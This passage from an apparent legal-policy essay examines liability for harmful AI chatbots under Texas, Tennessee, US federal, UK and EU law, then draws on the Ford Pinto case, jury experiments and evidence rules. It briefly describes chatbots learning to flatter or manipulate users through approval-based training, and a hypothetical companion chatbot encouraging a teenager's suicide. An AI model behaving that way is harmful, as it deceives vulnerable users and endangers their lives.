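The bill could also have missed some deliberate harm. It defined training as using data and other information to teach a system. A developer who put "encourage suicide" in a system prompt might not have met that definition, and so might have committed no offense.

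None of this became law. On April 23, 2026, legislators replaced the text with an order for a study, which the governor signed on May 22. The study is due by January 31, 2027, according to FastDemocracy's *SB 1493*. TACIR, the state commission carrying out the study, describes the original bill in its *Research Plan* (2026) as covering training "in such a way as might cause" harm. That wording covers much more than training a model to do something harmful, and a prosecutor might have read the bill the same way.

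### The GUARD Act

The first version of the U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2025) would have made it a crime to "design, develop, or make available" a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly disregarding, that it "poses a risk" of soliciting minors for sexual conduct. Every general-purpose chatbot poses some risk of this, and every competent developer knows it, so the mental element would have shielded almost no developers from liability.

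The Judiciary Committee's version, reported on May 11, 2026, no longer covers designing or developing a chatbot, only making one publicly available. The developer must know, or recklessly disregard, that the chatbot actually does something on the list, such as engaging minors in sexually explicit conduct or inducing them to commit suicide. The maximum fine rose from $100,000 to $250,000 per offense, with no prison term. That would be a small fine for a large company if releasing one chatbot is one offense, but if each child counts as a separate offense, the maximum for 1,000 children would be $250 million.

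Under this version, writing a bad rule is not a crime, but the rule is evidence of what the company knew at release. A tester's report could be better evidence, because a rule shows only what the model was supposed to do. The bill covers only chatbots whose responses are "not fully predetermined". Prosecutors would have to use older laws if a programmer wrote every word of a message urging children to harm themselves, though they would have little trouble proving intent.

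The Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved the GUARD Act on April 30 (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Civil liberties groups consider its language too broad, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January. Another bill, which would help abuse victims sue platforms that intentionally, knowingly or recklessly facilitated the abuse, may have better prospects. Senators have attached it to the annual defense bill, according to Mollenkamp's *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (2026).

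### Britain's offenses for image tools

The UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* became law on April 29. Section 72, which was not yet in force in July, makes it a crime to "make or adapt a thing for use for creating" child abuse images, punishable by up to five years in prison. A "thing" can be a program or an online service. People charged with possessing or supplying such a tool have a defense if they prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. That defense isn't available to people charged with making one, presumably because anyone who makes a tool for a purpose knows that purpose. An engineer who fine-tunes an image model on abuse images has plainly adapted it for that use. The section is much harder to apply to a general image model that users can manipulate into producing such images.

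Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since June 29, covers tools for faking intimate images of real people and carries up to three years in prison. A developer makes a tool "for use" in this way if a reasonable person, considering all the circumstances, would think so, and the developer's own account of its purpose doesn't settle the matter. The developer has a defense if it proves that it took all reasonable steps to prevent people from using the tool without the consent of the person shown. Section 99 is therefore written in terms of purpose but works much more like negligence. A jury considering a product like Grok's could look at the nudity mode, the images users were publicly requesting and the quality of the filters.

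The Act also makes it easier to convict companies. According to the law firm Wiggin's *Intimate Image Abuse and AI Chatbots*, a company is now criminally liable for any offense that a senior manager commits within their actual or apparent authority. Previously, this liability applied only to certain economic crimes.

### Laws that do not require intent

California's AB 316 took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1714.46* (2025). It bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill's sponsor, quoted in the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), cited cases in which AI had "coaxed children into self-harm".

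AB 316 changes the law less than it appears to, because defendants can still dispute causation and foreseeability and blame other people. It mainly bars developers from arguing that the model acted on its own as an intervening actor, an argument that Choi already considered weak. A developer may still argue, often with the same evidence, that nobody could have predicted what the model did.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use certain manipulative techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behavior in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. Regulators can therefore act on the effect without proving an aim. The article also refers to "purposefully manipulative" techniques, but under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, which don't bind courts, a system can qualify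 without any human intending the manipulation. For example, it might have learned to manipulate because its training rewarded human approval, which is much the same way GPT-4o learned to flatter. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive lets victims claim compensation. It applies, through national laws, to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, including software. An injured person must prove that a defect caused the damage, but not that the developer was at fault. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Unless a country has opted out of this defense, the developer can escape liability by proving that scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect. That defense might have worked for a company that fine-tuned a chatbot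 on insecure code in January 2025.

Product liability law is particularly hard to apply to chatbots because they cause injury through words. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. The new directive's preamble also excludes information from the meaning of "product". A claimant would have to argue, as in *Garcia*, that the defect lies in the software that produced the advice.

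In 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, published a model bill for US states to adopt. Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* treats harmful outputs as the product of the model whether or not anyone foresaw them. Developers of the most capable models could not defend themselves by showing that a model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or "contrary to its design". For example, OpenAI could not escape liability by showing that its Model Spec banned a reply. Plaintiffs would still have to prove a defect under the state's ordinary tests, with added attention to safety testing and human control.

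### One injury under all of these laws

Suppose a companion chatbot encourages a 15-year-old boy to attempt suicide, and he survives with serious injuries. In one version of the case, the developer wrote a rule telling the model to encourage any plan a user announces, "including suicide", and trained the model to follow it. In the other, the model learned this behavior from users' ratings, and nobody at the company specified or noticed it.

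| Law | Status in early December 2026 | Specified | Unspecified and unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas act | In force | Civil penalty, unless the company cures the violation | No violation |
| Tennessee bill, as introduced | Replaced by a study | Felony | Probably still a felony, for training a companion |
| GUARD Act, as reported | Not enacted | Crime | No crime, unless the company was reckless |
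| UK image-tool offenses | Section 99 in force | Not covered, since the chatbot made no image | Not covered |
| California's AB 316 | In force | The boy can sue, and autonomy is no defense | The same, but foreseeability is a real dispute |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | In force | Fine likely | Fine possible, because of the effect |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Applies from December 9 | Damages if the software is defective | The same |
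| Future of Life Institute bill | Proposal | Damages if the model is defective | The same |

The specification determines the outcome under the Texas act and usually under the GUARD Act. It hardly affects whether the boy receives compensation under the directive or the model bill, though it would make the defect easier to prove.

The Texas act and the GUARD Act differ most in a third version, in which nobody wrote the rule but a tester reported the behavior before launch and the company released the chatbot anyway. The release would be a crime under the GUARD Act because the company knew about the behavior. It would probably not violate the Texas act, because knowing about the encouragement is different from aiming at it. This version is closest to what plaintiffs allege in many real cases, where the parties dispute what a company learned and when.

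### Federal preemption

Congress could still override the state laws, but it had not done so by November 29, 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order is not a statute, however, and TACIR notes that it makes an exception for child safety.

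The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would block new state obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, but preserve generally applicable law and protections for minors. The Texas act and AB 316 would apparently survive, since neither is mainly about the blocked subjects. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a broader Senate draft from September, which would override state AI laws and impose a duty of care on AI companies. If that draft replaced the Texas act, developers in Texas would have to guard against harms they did not intend.

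### Should intent matter?

The best argument for requiring intent is fair notice. Before release, a developer can check whether any of its own instructions are meant to lead to suicide, but it can't read every reply the model will give. Without a mental element, guilt would also depend heavily on scale. Suppose two equally careful companies release models that each give one dangerous reply per 100 million conversations. The company with a million conversations has about a 1 percent chance of committing an offense, while the company with a billion should expect to commit ten. Damages can reasonably grow with the number of customers, but a criminal conviction should reflect something a person did wrong.

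Honest mistakes deserve some protection too. Hardly anyone foresaw the results of the insecure-code experiments, and prosecuting the first company to get the same results by accident would have been unjust.

An intent requirement doesn't cover most of what can go wrong with a trained model, because developers rarely describe the harmful behavior in advance. It also favors developers who write vague documents. A company that writes "be supportive" and lets users' ratings determine the rest faces less legal risk under the Texas act than one that writes down exactly how to answer a suicidal user and gets a sentence wrong, even if the two models behave identically.

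Intent is a sensible requirement for long prison sentences, but the Texas act uses it for modest civil penalties that a company can avoid by curing the violation. The reported version of the GUARD Act has a better test for punishing companies, because vague instructions don't help a company whose own testers have told it what the chatbot does. Its weakness is that it discourages testing, a problem Ramakrishnan also sees in tort law. Texas's protection for developers that find violations through testing would be more useful in such a law than in the Texas act.

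## The Ford Pinto and what courts do with written trade-offs

When liability depends on what a company knew, its lawyers have a reason to keep that knowledge out of its files. The usual cautionary tale is the Ford Pinto, a small 1970s car whose fuel tank could rupture in a rear-end collision. According to the popular account, much of which is wrong, Ford wrote a memo calculating that burn deaths would cost it less than an $11 repair, and a jury punished it for the memo.

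### What Ford's managers knew

In May 1972 Lilly Gray's six-month-old Pinto stalled on a California freeway, and a car hit it from behind at 28 to 37 mph. The Pinto caught fire. Gray died, and her passenger, 13-year-old Richard Grimshaw, survived with severe burns.

The California Court of Appeal's *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981) describes the evidence in the light most favorable to the plaintiffs, as an appeals court must after a verdict. In Ford's crash tests of the design, the fuel tank failed at 21 mph. Four changes costing $15.30 in total would have made it safe in a collision like Gray's. Engineers sent the test results to the vice presidents who approved the car. Harley Copp, a former executive who had run the crash tests, testified that senior managers knew of the danger and went ahead to save money. At a meeting in April 1971, managers discussed a report on how much Ford would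 save by postponing even minimal fixes.

The jury awarded Grimshaw $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, which was less than a day and a half of Ford's profit in 1976.

On appeal, Ford argued that malice required an intention to injure someone, but the judges held that conscious disregard of the probability of injury was enough. Ford also objected that the jury instructions referred to "possible" results, since a safer design is almost always possible. The judges agreed that "probable" was more accurate, but they upheld the award because the plaintiffs had argued that injury was virtually certain. The distinction between possible and probable harm helps anyone who writes a behavior specification, because listing a harm that might occur is not malice.

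Ford did better in criminal court. In August 1978 a van hit a 1973 Pinto in northern Indiana, killing the three teenage girls in the car. A county prosecutor charged Ford with reckless homicide. Richard Epstein, a law professor who criticized the prosecution, wrote that Ford got the trial moved to the small town of Winamac because of local prejudice. The maximum fine was only $30,000. Because the car was older than the homicide statute, prosecutors had to concentrate on Ford's failure to recall it or warn its owners in time. The judge excluded many of Ford's internal documents, and Ford argued that no comparable car would have survived the impact. In March 1980 the jury acquitted the company.

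### The memo about rollovers

The famous memo was not the report that Ford's managers discussed in 1971. The magazine investigation that made it famous, Mother Jones' *Pinto Madness* (1977), blamed a cost-benefit analysis for Ford's eight-year delay in improving the car. The figures, as Mother Jones (1977) printed them, compare the value of preventing burn deaths, burn injuries and burned vehicles with the cost of the change:

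Benefit: 180 × $200,000 + 180 × $67,000 + 2,100 × $700 ≈ $49.5 million

Cost: 12.5 million vehicles × $11 = $137.5 million

UCLA law professor Gary Schwartz corrected the story in a 1991 article, *The Myth of the Ford Pinto Case*. According to a summary on Overlawyered, a blog critical of product lawsuits, the memo was about fires in rollovers, not rear-end collisions. It covered all American cars, not just Pintos, and did not estimate what Ford would pay in lawsuits. Ford wrote it in response to a proposed federal safety rule.

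In *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions*, the economist W. Kip Viscusi (2015) agrees that the memo concerned rollovers but writes that lawyers used it in court to portray Ford as callous. The appeals judges relied on the crash tests, Copp's testimony and the 1971 report to explain what Ford's managers had known. Schwartz's correction doesn't clear Ford, because the evidence that the company put savings ahead of safety came from those sources rather than the memo.

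Viscusi himself objects to the memo's figure of $200,000 per death, which reflects the income a victim's family loses. People pay far more to reduce their own risk of dying than that figure implies. With the memo's other numbers unchanged, any value above about $690,000 per death would have favored the safer design. Critics can find this weakness only because Ford wrote the calculation down.

### Viscusi's mock jurors

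A similar calculation hurt General Motors in court. In 1973 the engineer Edward Ivey estimated for the company that preventing all fuel-fed fires would be worth about $2.20 per new car. In 1999 a Los Angeles jury that had seen Ivey's memo awarded six burn victims $4.8 billion in punitive damages, which the trial judge later cut to about $1.1 billion. One juror said that people were "just like numbers" to the company.

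We can't tell from such cases whether the memo caused the award, because the jurors also saw terrible injuries and a cheap fix. The cases are a skewed sample too, since an analysis that persuades a company to make a car safer seldom ends up in court. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, tested the effect on 489 adults eligible for jury service, and he later tested two more scenarios on another 206.

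Each participant read about one case, in which a carmaker could have prevented ten expected deaths by changing an electrical system at a cost of $40 million, or $400 per car. The company didn't make the change, though it did so in later models after the case. A court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation. Participants read standard instructions on punitive damages, then decided whether to award any and how much.

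| What the company had done | Favored punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| No analysis | 85 percent | $1 million |
| Valued each life at $800,000, like the court | About the same | $3.5 million |
| Valued each life at $3 million, like the federal safety regulator | No lower | $10 million |
| An engineer did an analysis, but the company ignored it | 89 percent | $3 million |
| Explained that such analyses had led to other safety improvements | 76 percent | $1 million |

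At the regulator's value, the change would have cost $40 million and saved lives worth $30 million, so the company wasn't negligent under Hand's formula. Yet 85 percent of participants wanted to punish it even when it had calculated nothing. Doing the calculation mainly increased the damages they awarded. Viscusi suggests that jurors started from the company's value for a life and went higher, which would explain why the company that used the highest value fared worst.

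His accounts differ on whether analysis made punitive awards more frequent. The abstract of the 2000 article reports that it did, while the 2015 article reports larger awards but no change in their frequency. The fall to 76 percent in the last scenario could be due to chance, because it is a difference of nine points between groups of about 100 people.

In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, a published reply to Viscusi, MacCoun found the main result unsurprising after the Pinto controversy. He described Ford as rejecting an $11 change to each Pinto on the basis of a cost-benefit analysis, so the popular version of the story had reached the law reviews too. Real jurors also deliberate, hear experts for both sides and know that a judge may reduce the award, whereas Viscusi's experiments measure something closer to a first reaction.

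Most behavior specifications don't put a dollar value on harm. The instruction to leave doctors out of fasting advice, for example, doesn't include the cost of a hospital stay. A launch memo would be closer to Ford's, especially if it reported that mentioning doctors would reduce use of the chatbot by 2 percent. If Viscusi's results apply here, the company would be better off having recorded how shorter answers benefit users and which other precautions it took than having put a dollar value on the injuries.

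### A company's own rules as evidence

Judges are more cautious than jurors about what a document proves. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) examines 107 reported decisions that discuss standards, from federal regulations to companies' internal policies. It finds that complying with a standard almost never settles a case and that violating one is rarely enough by itself. Hurwitz and Lu's keyword searches missed some decisions, and they used ChatGPT to look for patterns and write first drafts, so the survey is a better guide to which kinds of argument courts hear than to how often each succeeds.

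Courts generally treat an internal policy as relevant but not decisive. It can be powerful evidence when a company increases a risk by breaking its own rule. Hurwitz and Lu cite *Commonwealth v. Angelo Todesca Corp.* (2006), in which Massachusetts's highest court upheld a company's conviction for vehicular homicide. One of the company's trucks had backed over a police officer, and the truck lacked the working alarm that the company's safety policy required.

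But breaking its own strict rule doesn't prove that a company was negligent. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), a customer slipped on a puddle in a store's garden section. The trial judge told jurors that Wal-Mart's manuals could show what degree of care the company regarded as ordinary. Indiana's Supreme Court ordered a new trial. Jurors could consider the manuals, but they had to measure Wal-Mart's conduct against what a reasonable person would do, not against Wal-Mart's opinion. The court did not want to discourage companies from asking more of their staff than the law requires.

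The same reasoning protects a developer whose specification tells a model to mention a doctor in every answer about food. If the model gives someone a soup recipe without mentioning a doctor, it breaks a rule that a reasonable developer might never have written. (A claim that the model departed from its intended design doesn't depend on reasonable care.) But if the model doesn't mention a doctor when a diabetic asks about fasting, the rule is good evidence that the developer knew what precaution to take.

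Plaintiffs sometimes argue that a company that announces a policy takes on a legal duty to follow it. Hurwitz and Lu note that courts usually require proof that someone relied on the promise or that the promise increased the risk. Few users of a chatbot have read its specification, so few could prove reliance. A parent who allowed a child to use the chatbot because of a published rule about minors would have a better case.

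### Later fixes

Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars a plaintiff from using safety measures the defendant took after an injury as proof of negligence, a defect or the need for a warning. Otherwise, a company might hesitate to fix a danger because the fix could look like an admission of fault. The plaintiff can still use the later measure for other purposes, such as proving that a precaution was feasible if the defendant disputes it. For example, if a developer testifies that no model could reliably mention doctors, jurors may hear evidence that the developer's next model reliably did so.

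California's rule is narrower because it does not bar evidence of later safety changes in strict product liability claims. The state's Supreme Court held this in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), where it let jurors hear that a vehicle maker had switched from aluminum to iron in a gearbox after an accident. OpenAI's later revisions of the Model Spec could therefore be admissible on some of the Raines' claims, but not to prove negligence.

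The timing also works differently for software that millions of people use at once. Suppose a developer corrects its fasting instruction on May 1 but leaves an older model running. Rule 407 restricts how a user injured in April can use the correction as evidence. A user whom the old model injures in June can show the jury the correction, because it predates the injury and proves that the developer knew about the problem. Many federal courts also treat an investigation of what went wrong as separate from the repair, so a plaintiff may be able to use the investigators' report even if evidence of the repair is excluded.

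Standards that other organizations publish later raise a similar problem. In one Mississippi case in Hurwitz and Lu's survey, the court refused to infer what the industry widely knew in 1974 from a 1975 engineering standard alone. But a federal appeals court let a plaintiff use a later standard to help show that a safer design was feasible. Likewise, an AI safety standard from 2027 might help prove that a precaution was possible in 2026, but not that developers knew they needed it.

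### Deliberate ignorance

A court can treat a company as knowing a fact that it deliberately avoided learning. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a company copied a rival's deep fryer and then asked a lawyer to check for patents without mentioning the copying. The US Supreme Court treated this willful blindness as knowledge that the design infringed a patent. Willful blindness requires that the defendant believe there is a high probability that a fact exists and deliberately act to avoid learning of it.

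If a tester tells the fasting chatbot's manager that the chatbot is probably sending diabetics to hospital, and the manager cancels a study so that nobody can confirm this, a court could treat the manager as knowing about the injuries. This doctrine, called willful blindness, requires suspicion, so a manager who never thought about diabetics is at most negligent. The doctrine is hardest to apply to a company that tests very little, because the company may suspect that its model has dangerous faults without suspecting any particular one.

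### When a specification helps the defense

A specification can also be good evidence of care, because it can record that a developer thought about a danger, chose a precaution and told its staff to apply it. According to Hurwitz and Lu, courts often regard compliance with safety standards as evidence against the conscious disregard that punitive damages require. In a Georgia case, a judge rejected punitive damages because a forklift met the relevant standards. Some states restrict this defense. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held in 2023 that a maker can't use compliance with industry standards to defend a design against a strict liability claim.

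Instructions are easier to defend when they include reasons. "Don't suggest seeing a doctor" looks bad by itself, but it looks better if the author added that people start to ignore warnings attached to every answer, and that the chatbot must still warn anyone who mentions insulin, pregnancy or an eating disorder. A reason written before the injury is also more believable than one a lawyer offers three years later.

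Plaintiffs can use such documents more freely than the company can. They may generally quote a company's own statements against it as proof that those statements are true. The hearsay rule restricts the company from using its own out-of-court statements in the same way. The company can often avoid the rule by offering the document only to show what its staff believed at the time, which is usually what it needs to prove in a dispute over conscious disregard.

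A published specification is less useful as a warning, because someone who is deciding whether to skip a meal will not see a frank sentence about a model's failures deep in a long document. A developer who wants credit for warning that person should put the warning in the chat.

### The incentive not to look

Although Ramakrishnan warns that liability discourages developers from investigating risks, he mostly favors negligence law for AI. He acknowledges that to prove negligence, plaintiffs look for a developer's internal deliberations, precautions and trade-offs. Publicity about what they find can hurt the company more than the damages do. Such publicity has often served the public, but a developer that expects it may prefer to deliberate less or keep fewer records.

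Whether testing pays depends on what the developer would do with the result. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a chatbot has a fault that will cost the developer $50 million in damages. If it doesn't test, its expected loss is $5 million. A test costs $500,000, and if the fault is easy to fix for $2 million, testing is the better choice:

$0.5 million + 0.1 × $2 million = $0.7 million.

If the only remedy is to withdraw the chatbot at a cost of $60 million, the answer changes:

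$0.5 million + 0.1 × $60 million = $6.5 million.

If the developer finds the fault and keeps selling the chatbot, it also risks punitive damages. A developer therefore has the strongest incentive not to look for faults that nobody knows how to fix cheaply, which are also the faults that other developers and the public most need to hear about.

One reply is that a company's knowledge can come out in court even if it avoids formal documents. In discovery, the stage of a lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant records, plaintiffs can obtain emails and chat messages and question employees under oath. Copp's testimony would have damaged Ford even without the 1971 report. Sending a document to a lawyer doesn't hide the facts in it either, since attorney-client privilege protects only the communication itself.

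Careful wording gave General Motors little protection. Viscusi quotes a company memo telling staff to avoid words and phrases such as "defect", "dangerous", "safety", "deathtrap" and "you're toast". GM classified a faulty ignition switch, which could cut a car's power and disable its airbags, as a convenience issue. By 2007 it had estimated that a recall would cost $100 million, but it didn't start one until 2014. GM at first attributed 13 deaths to the switch, but by January 2015 the administrator of its compensation fund had accepted 50 death claims. The list of words to avoid became an exhibit to GM's settlement with the federal safety regulator.

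This reply works better against a developer that hid a danger than against one that never looked for it. Discovery can uncover an email about a test, but not the result of a test that nobody ran. If the developer never tested, a plaintiff has to argue that failing to test was itself negligent. That is a good argument when the danger is well known and the test is cheap, as was the case for flattery before the April 2025 update to GPT-4o. It is much weaker when only the developer could discover the danger.

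Legislators can require developers to look for risks in their models. Ramakrishnan notes that California and New York already require the largest developers to adopt safety protocols against catastrophic behavior by their models, including conduct that would be murder, extortion or theft if a person did it. Those laws wouldn't cover bad advice about fasting. He doesn't think changes to tort law can remove the disincentive to look for risks, so he wants government bodies or independent experts to ensure that developers investigate and reduce them.

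Viscusi would instead protect the documents. If a company used the federal government's methods and official value for a life, and calculated that a safety feature was not worth its cost, the company could show the analysis to jurors but plaintiffs could not. A company that rejected a feature after calculating that it was worth the cost would get no protection. The proposal suits carmakers, because there are regulator-approved methods for estimating crash deaths. Nobody has an accepted method for estimating how many suicides or hospital stays a sentence in a specification will cause, so an AI developer could choose assumptions that made almost any precaution look too expensive.

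### What insurance will pay for

A company can also lose insurance coverage because of a written trade-off. Standard business liability policies exclude bodily injury that is "expected or intended from the standpoint of the insured". California law bars insurers from covering a policyholder's willful acts, whatever the policy provides, and the state's courts don't allow insurance for punitive damages.

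Courts disagree about when harm is "expected". Many apply the exclusion only if the policyholder was practically certain of the harm, while others require less. The company that calculated 500 injuries a year from its fasting instruction expected them in the ordinary sense, even though tort law would not treat that statistical knowledge as intent. In *City of Carter Lake v. Aetna* (1979), sewage repeatedly flooded a house because a city's pump kept failing. A federal appeals court made the insurer pay for the first flood but not the later ones, because by then the city knew the cause and had taken a calculated risk. An insurer could make a similar argument about a developer that kept an instruction in use after its own staff had counted the injuries.

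Plaintiffs therefore have a reason not to prove intent. If a family convinces a jury that a small start-up intended its chatbot's harm, the insurer may owe nothing, and the start-up may have no money of its own. The family might collect more by proving only negligence. This matters less if the defendant is as large as OpenAI or Meta, which can pay most judgments itself, or if the policy excludes AI altogether. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording for excluding injuries that arise from generative AI, and that exclusion applies whether or not anyone specified the behavior.
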